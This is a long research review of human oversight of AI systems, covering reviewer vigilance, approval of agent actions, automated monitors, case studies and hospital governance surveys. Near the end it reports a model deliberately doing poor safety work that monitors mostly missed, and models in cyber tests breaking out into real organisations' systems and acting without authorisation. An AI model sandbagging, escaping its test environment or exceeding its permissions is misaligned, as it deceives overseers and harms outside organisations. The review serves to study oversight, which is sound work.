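The AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases in the mammography experiment and in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. A deployer would hardly tolerate a system that erred so often, and people find rare targets harder to spot. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a visual search experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in real cancer screening and baggage checks.

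Reviewers still miss fewer errors in total when the system is more accurate. At those miss rates, they would miss 35 errors per 1,000 cases when half the cases are wrong and three when 1% are. But an office that measured its reviewers' miss rate during a pilot with many errors would expect them to miss fewer than one of the ten errors that occur at the 1% rate. Searching an image is quite different from reading a benefits file, so the direction of the effect probably carries over better than its size.

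Wandering attention seems to be part of the cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion from 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, drivers of partly automated cars and people doing surveillance work also get worse at noticing critical events over time. The paper offers this as evidence against some critics' view that fading attention is largely a product of dull laboratory tasks.

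Reviewers are also poor at noticing when a system becomes less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with a diagnostic system whose reliability fell over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only six (12.5%) mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell slightly, but a deployer cannot act on a loss of trust that reviewers do not report.

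### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they send a message, delete a file or run a command. Users who see many requests may start to approve them without reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, described it as a core weakness when they responded to a US government consultation.

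People approve many unsafe requests even before they tire. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The file name and recipient look fine, so the reviewer has to know where the data came from to catch the problem. Each participant saw one of four versions of the request.

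| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

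The advantage of the summary over the plain log is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers clearly made better decisions when they had more information, but they took about twice as long as with the short description. At 500 requests a day, a reviewer would work 4.6 hours instead of 2.3, and 12 requests are too few to tell whether anyone would still be reading carefully by the end.

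In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Some of their approvals were probably deliberate, because 30 of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group's blocking rate was about 68%.

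Another group in Yan's study set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and later approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually. Yan recruited some of the group's members separately, without randomisation, which weakens the comparison.

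Real reviewers seem to relax over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also commented on the code about a fifth less often as they gained experience, while approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. The study did not measure the quality of the code, so the reviewers may have been partly right to approve more of it.

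Developers who review AI-written code carefully may not review agents' actions as carefully. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code still often approved some type of agent action without a close look. Some users stop reviewing actions entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that 80 involved automatically approved actions, in some cases because users had turned off the approval prompts.

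### Remedies

**Warnings** have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with AI advice that was wrong for one type of pattern. They misclassified 32% of those patterns if the researchers had warned them about AI errors and 35% if not, compared with 4% for people without AI. The warning helped more in the next phase, when the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

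**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But Chanda's physicians all answered first and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed with them and was wrong. Deciding first also didn't help people notice the diagnostic system's decline. When asked directly, 8 of the 24 who decided first had noticed it, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the AI's answer first.

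Whether reviewers decide before or after seeing the AI's answer may matter less for overall accuracy. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to a summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). Deciding first also requires reviewers to do the whole task themselves, which removes much of the reason for using AI.

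**Explanations** can make advice more useful without making its errors easier to catch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. But when GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 30% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (25% to 31%). Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so a few unusual cases could have shifted these rates considerably.

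Sources can mislead in a similar way. Chanda's physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since some questions were probably more confusing than others. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Deployers could sensibly check whether this condition holds before adding explanations.

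Making AI errors easier to correct may be the cheapest way to get reviewers to correct more of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants corrected fewer errors when they had to type in the right value, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. An office could let reviewers reject an output with one click and send it to a colleague for correction.

**Lower workload** is harder to judge from short experiments. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can be less safe than referring fewer, because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones. In Yan's study, a group that saw 10 prompts instead of 18 blocked no more of the excessive actions, but the whole study took participants about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough to get tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating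 reviewers between tasks, splitting long jobs into shifts and keeping oversight away from people who benefit from approval. These suggestions are plausible but need testing over weeks of real work.

### Automated checkers

An AI system can check a person's work, which reverses the usual roles. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a second reading by AI was associated with a 42.6-point gain for emergency specialists on subtle cases of collapsed lung. The paper also cites evidence that junior doctors gain most from a correct alert and are most easily misled by a wrong one.

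Automated checkers can also monitor other AI systems, and they work best where a violation leaves a trace in the records. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file, without relying on the agent's own account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

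If the checker only refers actions to a person, whether a violation is stopped still depends on that person. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved routine actions and referred ten others, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. If a checker flagged 89% of violations and reviewers refused 76% of those, together they would stop 68%. Letting the checker block actions directly avoids this loss, but somebody must then handle the legitimate actions it blocks.

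Yan also tested a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, so that a user can ban a whole category. It let through 14% of the tools in banned categories and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concluded that the classifier was not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

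A checker can also direct human attention without making the decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. The traffic light requires three extra model ratings per case, and it would presumably show green for any error that all three models shared.

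Poor work is harder to detect than a forbidden action because it may break no rule. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had deliberately done poor work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. A deployer with an automated checker therefore still needs people to recheck a random sample of the AI's work.

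### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that requiring oversight can make matters worse. A flawed algorithm looks acceptable once a human has the final say, and front-line staff get blamed for its errors rather than the agency that chose it. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review this case before the agency could go ahead.

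Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight fails easily and that bad designs give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think organisations can design oversight that works, with named and trained overseers who have enough time and the power to intervene. They would also have other staff watch for patterns over days or weeks, which someone checking one case at a time will probably miss. They consider oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

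The two positions differ mainly over what an agency may do while it lacks evidence. Hossain's experiment partly supports the designers, since a better request screen raised the share of unsafe requests refused from 45% to 76%. But nearly a quarter still got through, and nobody could have predicted either figure from a written oversight plan. For high-stakes uses, Green therefore seems right to put evidence before deployment. M-25-21 does not meet his standard because it requires no measured catch rate. The standard need not amount to a ban, since Grimon and Mills's trial is close to the evidence he asks for and its results favoured using the algorithm.

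An agency could not assume that its own reviewers would catch errors at the rates measured in the experiments. Most participants were volunteers who handled a few cases in one sitting, and often a third to a half of those cases contained errors. The short sessions and frequent errors probably raised catch rates above what reviewers would achieve at work, while the lack of real consequences and of colleagues to consult probably lowered them.

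The agency would do better to plant errors in its own reviewers' ordinary work, at a realistic rate, and, before a decision takes effect, remove any they miss. To measure a catch rate near 75% to within ten percentage points, it would need about 72 planted errors. At the benefits office, that means adding one or two a day for ten weeks.

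## Case reports in which the organisation decided the outcome

At work, the organisation has to supply the reviewer, the instructions and the time to read them. Case reports are the best evidence of what happens when it does or doesn't, because in experiments the researchers supply all three. The cases here are two screening tools in a school system, a fatal crash during a road test, the sepsis alert at the University of Michigan and a set of security tests at Anthropic.

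### Two screening tools in a school system

In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) describe two AI projects in a large national school system. They do not name the system, but all three work at the AI research centre of the Philippine Department of Education. One tool estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs. The other analyses recordings of pupils reading and speaking for signs of learning difficulties. Neither tool makes a diagnosis. A flagged child is supposed to go to someone qualified to assess the problem.

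The photograph project's team visited one school and had an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools took over six more months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites and fit its visits into the school calendar. About a dozen schools have now used the tool, but it remains somewhere between internal validation and a limited pilot. Its training data covered too few kinds of place, flagged children needed somewhere to be referred, and the school system had not settled how its units could share pupils' health-related data.

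The speech tool grew out of an earlier project, which the team abandoned because the data it needed did not exist in usable form. The tool is now in a limited pilot. Before any wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, protection against stigmatising labels, formal referral routes, ethics and consent procedures, limits on data retention, and a plan for changes of leadership. Only their two other demands, monitoring and a comparison with existing screening, directly concern how well the tool works.

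The school system's own staff found these gaps before a national rollout. Their caution looks sensible, because if the photograph tool flagged 500 children in a district whose health staff could examine only 100, the other 400 families would get worrying news and no help.

The obstacles were not as clearly institutional as Legara and colleagues suggest, though. They report no accuracy figures for either tool, so readers have to take their word that both were technically promising. A model trained on pupils from too few places also has a technical problem, even if slow approvals caused it. Holding a tool back may also have left some children it would have flagged without help, and nobody has estimated how many.

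### The Institutional Alignment Readiness framework

Legara and colleagues asked which conditions, if missing, would have made it irresponsible to deploy a working system in these two projects. They grouped the answers into five dimensions, which make up the Institutional Alignment Readiness framework. An assessor applies the framework to one institution, one system and one proposed scale of use.

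| Dimension | What an assessor looks for | Where it arose in the school projects |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | A route to approval, someone with authority to decide, trained operators, a fit with daily work | Months of negotiation over access to schools |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Representative data that the institution can collect and share at the necessary scale | Narrow training data for one tool; no usable data for the other's first version |
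| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers, power to override, referral routes, stable staffing | Referral routes for both tools |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money for running, maintaining and retraining the system after the pilot | Continuity planning for the speech tool |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, consent, ethics review, a way to contest results | Sharing of health-related data; consent for speech recordings |

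The assessor then decides whether the institution is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot, broader deployment or none of these yet. A *blocking* deficit rules out deployment, as when nobody has established that sharing the data is legal. A *scoping* deficit limits the system to a pilot, as when only a few operators have the training. A *monitoring* deficit allows deployment while somebody keeps track of the problem. A deficit that blocks one system may only limit the scope of another.

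The order in which an institution meets the conditions also matters. The photograph team needed a legal basis and approvals before it could collect representative data. For the speech tool, the rules on consent and data determined which staff could see a risk score, and therefore who could review it and refer the child. A school system that hired reviewers before settling these rules might have found that they were not allowed to see the scores.

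Legara and colleagues refuse to turn the dimensions into a score. They set no weights or cutoffs and don't say whether strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, because two projects are too few to justify such rules. This seems right, since an average could hide the absence of anyone qualified to review the output if the budget was generous.

Without cutoffs, an institution eager to go ahead can call a blocking deficit a scoping one. The best protection is the choice of assessors. Legara and colleagues want technical leads, compliance specialists, frontline operators and an external reviewer to do the assessment together before a pilot begins, record it, and revisit it at every later decision about scale. M-25-21, the US federal memo, requires only a reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system. A deployer can also set some cutoffs itself. If the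 office needs 80 hours of review a day under the coverage formula but has only 30, the deficit blocks full deployment however the assessors classify it.

The evidence from the two projects doesn't establish Legara and colleagues' strongest claim, that each dimension is "independently necessary". Both projects had several gaps at once, so neither shows that any single gap would have been enough to stop a responsible deployment. The evidence is weakest for money, since neither project is reported to have run out of it. The framework also fits the two projects partly because Legara and colleagues built it from them. They accept that independent teams need to try it in other sectors and countries before anyone recommends it for general use.

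### Uber's test vehicles

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system and was running it on public roads, so it was both provider and deployer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the company as well as the car.

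According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it left the response to the human operator, as it was designed to do. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down.

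An assessor using the human oversight indicators in Legara's framework might well have passed Uber. Its operators trained for at least three weeks, including with dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and had to pass written and driving tests. They could take over the car at any moment, and company policy banned phones. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

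The missing condition was supervision of the operators. The Tempe centre had 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. A camera filmed each operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings. The group had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. An assessor therefore needs to ask whether there are reviewers and who checks that they are reviewing.

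Uber had also removed a safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person who logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars, and argued that a new tablet had made the logging easier. The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified the work but concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and no backup. The vigilance experiments support this conclusion, since a lone operator must watch for hours for something that rarely happens.

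Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber managers reviewing recordings had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. The high-reliability organisations described earlier would have treated 18 such cases as evidence of a problem with the job, but the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised how automation makes operators complacent. Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so no one can calculate how common phone use was.

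The operator had been in the single-person role for nearly five months when the crash happened. Uber stopped road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each car again had two people, and a camera system now sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. It expected a full safety management system to take four to five years to put in place. In August 2020 it promised to publish more about its safety work (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

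The investigation gives good reason to think that weak supervision contributed to the death, but not that it was the only cause. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Better software alone might have prevented the crash. In Uber's own simulation, a version from six months later braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. It is less certain that a second person would have prevented it, because that person might have been looking at the laptop.

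### The committee that switched off Michigan's sepsis alert

The University of Michigan's hospital listened when staff complained about its sepsis alert in April 2020, and switched the alert off. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) credit the decision to the hospital's clinical AI governing committee, which one of them chairs. They explain that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which caused spurious alerts.

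They recommend, based partly on this experience, that clinicians report when a system's output stops matching their own judgement or when something on the ward has changed. The committee would make reporting easy, tell people what happened to the concerns they reported, and watch for changes that no single ward would see, such as new equipment or a software update. Operators at Uber could also report each other's violations, but the company had no comparable body to check whether the reports pointed to a wider problem.

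The committee acted quickly, though an automatic count of alerts might have shown the problem slightly sooner. In the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of patients who set off an alert stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. It was 11% a week after that case, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. Anyone plotting the weekly figure would probably have noticed the rise by the second week, and Michigan paused its alerts in about the fourth. These figures are averages across all the hospitals, so Michigan's own may have risen earlier or later.

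The committee could not have learned from a count of alerts why they were increasing. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which left a sicker group of patients on the wards. The committee could reasonably act without settling this, because nurses were getting more alerts than they could use and the hospital could go back to detecting sepsis without the alerts.

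The alert had been weak before the pandemic as well. Researchers at the hospital later tested it on nearly 40,000 stays from 2018 and 2019 and measured an area under the curve of 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The alert went off for almost one patient in five, and most of those patients did not have sepsis. Nurses are well placed to notice a sudden flood of alerts, but if a tool has always been mediocre, they have nothing to compare it with. To find that weakness, a hospital needs outcome data and someone to analyse it, preferably during a silent trial, before staff start to see the tool's output. Finlayson and colleagues suggest such a trial for new settings.

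The Michigan case is good evidence that a complaints route and a body with authority can stop a system within weeks. None of these accounts compares patient outcomes before and after the pause, so they are not evidence that stopping the system helped patients. The description of the committee's decision also comes partly from its chair.

A readiness assessment before launch could not have replaced the committee. Legara and colleagues propose that a team repeat its assessment whenever the institution considers moving to a new stage, but the pandemic arrived between stages, when no such decision was due.

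### Misconfigured security tests at Anthropic

AI companies test whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks by giving it a practice target inside a closed environment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, in tests built by an outside company, Irregular, its models had left the practice target and entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did, and neither company knew.

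Nobody had properly checked the connection before the tests began, and nobody was watching closely enough while they ran. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, which prompted Anthropic to start searching its records of 141,006 test runs two days later. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found the three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the search. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

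The search covered only the runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, and that belief was wrong. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records it had left out. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Reviewing a sample of records after each test would have been a poor substitute for checking the connection beforehand, which covers every run that uses the same set-up. The three incidents found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of those six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that records of a simulated attack are full of suspicious activity by design, and that the real incidents usually came late, after hundreds of steps.

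Irregular also says it worked under time pressure, typically with 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, each with thousands of runs. Its staff normally check that the invented company in a test doesn't share a name with a real one, but they missed a little-known website in one test that several customers used. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats the incidents as a supply-chain problem, much like the hypothetical 200 banks that all buy the same faulty model. However, Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents came from a different one.

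Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Testers must now verify the set-up before every test, state in the instructions what is off limits, and run a monitor that ends the test and alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds. Irregular plans to document each set-up and agree it with the customer.

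Anthropic already had general security capacity. It had begun a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By its own account, that effort overlooked the tests, especially those run by outside companies. This illustrates why an organisation's general maturity is a poor guide to its readiness for a particular use. Legara's framework would not have helped much, because it covers only the receiving institution. The paper proposes a companion assessment for providers, but even two good assessments could have missed a misunderstanding between the companies. An assessor would have had to ask each company separately whether the environment was connected to the internet, and then compare the answers.

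Anthropic also reports that in the same spring its staff were building training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than reviewers could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. This resembles the overloaded queue in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, although Anthropic slowed the flow of work, which the reviewer in the model could not do.

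In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the missing check was necessary for the harm but does not fully explain it. In a separate incident, one of the same models also took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a check for an unintended connection would have found nothing wrong.

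The first account of an incident is often provisional, and the company that made the mistake wrote this one in a week. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which will have access to Anthropic's records and staff for at least eight weeks.

### Who noticed, and how often this happens

Routine monitoring did not give the first warning at Uber, Michigan or Anthropic. Nurses raised the alarm at Michigan, a competitor's announcement prompted Anthropic to investigate, and nobody at Uber acted until a woman had died. Mayo Clinic's weekly counts did catch faults, and published cases understate how often monitoring works because faults caught early are seldom written up.

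The cases also can't show how often a missing condition leads to harm. Investigators and regulators examine cases where something has already gone wrong, as with the US order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition. Nobody has counted the test cars that ran with a single unsupervised operator and hit no one, or the hospitals that ignored their nurses and harmed no patients. In the school projects, the institution held the tools back, so nobody knows what a full rollout would have done.

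The hospitals in Wong's study belonged to four health systems with the same sepsis alert, and COVID-19 reached all of them within a few weeks. If some kept the alert on while Michigan switched it off, researchers could have compared how quickly their sepsis patients received antibiotics, which would give some idea of how much the committee's decision helped. The other hospitals would have differed from Michigan in many ways, but the comparison would still be better evidence than one hospital's favourable account of its own decision.

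## Surveys and cost studies of deployers' governance capacity

Surveys can give a rough estimate of how many deployers lack the people or data to supervise their AI, which case reports cannot. Some of the best figures come from US hospitals, because the American Hospital Association surveys all of them about their information technology and has recently asked whether they test their AI.

### How many hospitals test their own tools

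Paige Nong and colleagues published an analysis of the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, according to McDill (2025) in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias. Both figures count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, as Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*.

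The 2024 survey results can support a claim that four-fifths of hospitals using predictive models check them or that fewer than half do, depending on what counts as checking. The survey asked what share of a hospital's predictive models somebody had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive models had tested at least a few for accuracy, and 71% had tested most or all. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey with a slightly wider group of users. It reports that 47% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after deployment, while a third had not done any of the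 three for most of their models.

The table gives the share of users in each group that carried out each check on most or all of their models in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
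| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Accuracy testing differs more by system membership than by hospital size. The rate is nine percentage points higher in large hospitals than in small ones, but 35 points higher in hospitals that belong to a system than in independent ones. The gap between system and independent hospitals grew between 2023 and 2024, as accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% in system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% in independent ones.

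Part of this gap may come from the survey question. A small hospital can truthfully answer yes if its parent system tested the tool at another site, although the result may not hold for its own patients. For-profit hospitals reported the same figure for accuracy as for bias in each year (85% in the first, 83% in the second), so a few head offices probably answered for many hospitals.

Generative AI has spread faster than the published evidence on how hospitals check it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals with generative AI built into their health records rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, or 77% in 2025 including tools outside the records. Critical access hospitals were less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but there was no significant difference for generative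 AI. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) also included questions on local testing of generative tools, but Richwine and colleagues report only adoption.

Hospitals that checked their predictive models more thoroughly may have been slower to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that 40% of the hospitals that did all three checks already used generative AI in 2024, compared with 61% of those that did only one. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year.

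### Why the true figures are probably lower

In self-reports like these, respondents tend to overstate what their organisations do, because they know which answer sounds responsible and nobody asks them for proof. A hospital could, for example, count an afternoon's work in a spreadsheet as an evaluation. An outside certifier could at least ask to see the results.

Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, down from 58% in 2023. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership, region and a few other characteristics, but they could not correct for how diligently hospitals check their models. If hospitals that neglect their models were less willing to respond, the survey would overstate how many hospitals check them.

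The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet 15% answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 18% did so when asked about monitoring. A clinical department may have been doing this work at some of these hospitals, but the problems it finds are unlikely to be fixed quickly if the head of technology does not know about the monitoring.

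Questions about governance in general are even easier to answer yes to. In a 2025 survey of members of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, 70% of finance leaders said they had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% a year earlier. Only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. At least a fifth must therefore have had a process but not enough of those resources.

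The evidence on budgets is weaker. Advisory Board (2025) reports a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market-research firm Black Book. The median hospital allocated 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety to AI governance and safety. The figure was 6.8% in large systems and 2.3% in small hospitals, whose budgets are presumably also smaller.

### What a review costs

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the few published counts of the hours spent on an audit. The team audited two models at Stanford's hospital, one from Epic and one from Stanford, that predict which patients may die within about a year so that doctors can discuss their wishes with them in time. The audit took 115 person-hours and covered five combinations of model and department, or about 23 person-hours each.

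To save time, the auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years, rather than waiting to record actual deaths. They offered chocolates to encourage replies. Doctors' answers are an uncertain substitute for outcomes, because in earlier studies they had identified anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who later died.

Still, the audit found that among general medical inpatients, Epic's model at its higher threshold flagged 20% of those whose death would not have surprised their doctor, while Stanford's own model flagged 69%. Stanford's model also flagged more than three times as many patients overall, so acting on its flags would take more staff time.

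The 115 hours are less than three weeks' work for one person, but the audit took eight to ten months. Much of that time was presumably spent waiting for data and doctors' replies. Stanford also had its own data scientists, and the paper has 27 authors. A small hospital would probably need more hours and might not have anyone who could do the work.

At an assumed $100 an hour, the audit would cost $11,500. If it replaced the $3,000 evaluation in the earlier drift example, the best interval between evaluations would rise from about five weeks to nearly ten. A deployer can't repeat an eight-month audit every ten weeks, so it would need to follow a full audit with quicker, cheaper checks.

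Newer research has not produced a standard cost estimate. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 12 deployments of AI for tasks such as documentation and scheduling, and found no cost estimate that other hospitals could safely adopt. It cites a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% operating costs.

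A tool that drafts nurses' handover notes at three Taiwanese hospitals cost between $1,871 and $2,464 a month to run and saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours. Nurses still had to check and correct every note. The hospitals could use the saved hours to fund a monitoring post only if they cut overtime or moved staff, and the study did not show that they had.

At UW Health in Wisconsin, staff met weekly to review an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. After a template change, the accuracy of its documentation for diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. Monitoring revealed the drop, and the hospital had to redesign the template and retrain staff. A budget for the monitoring dashboard alone would not have covered that work.

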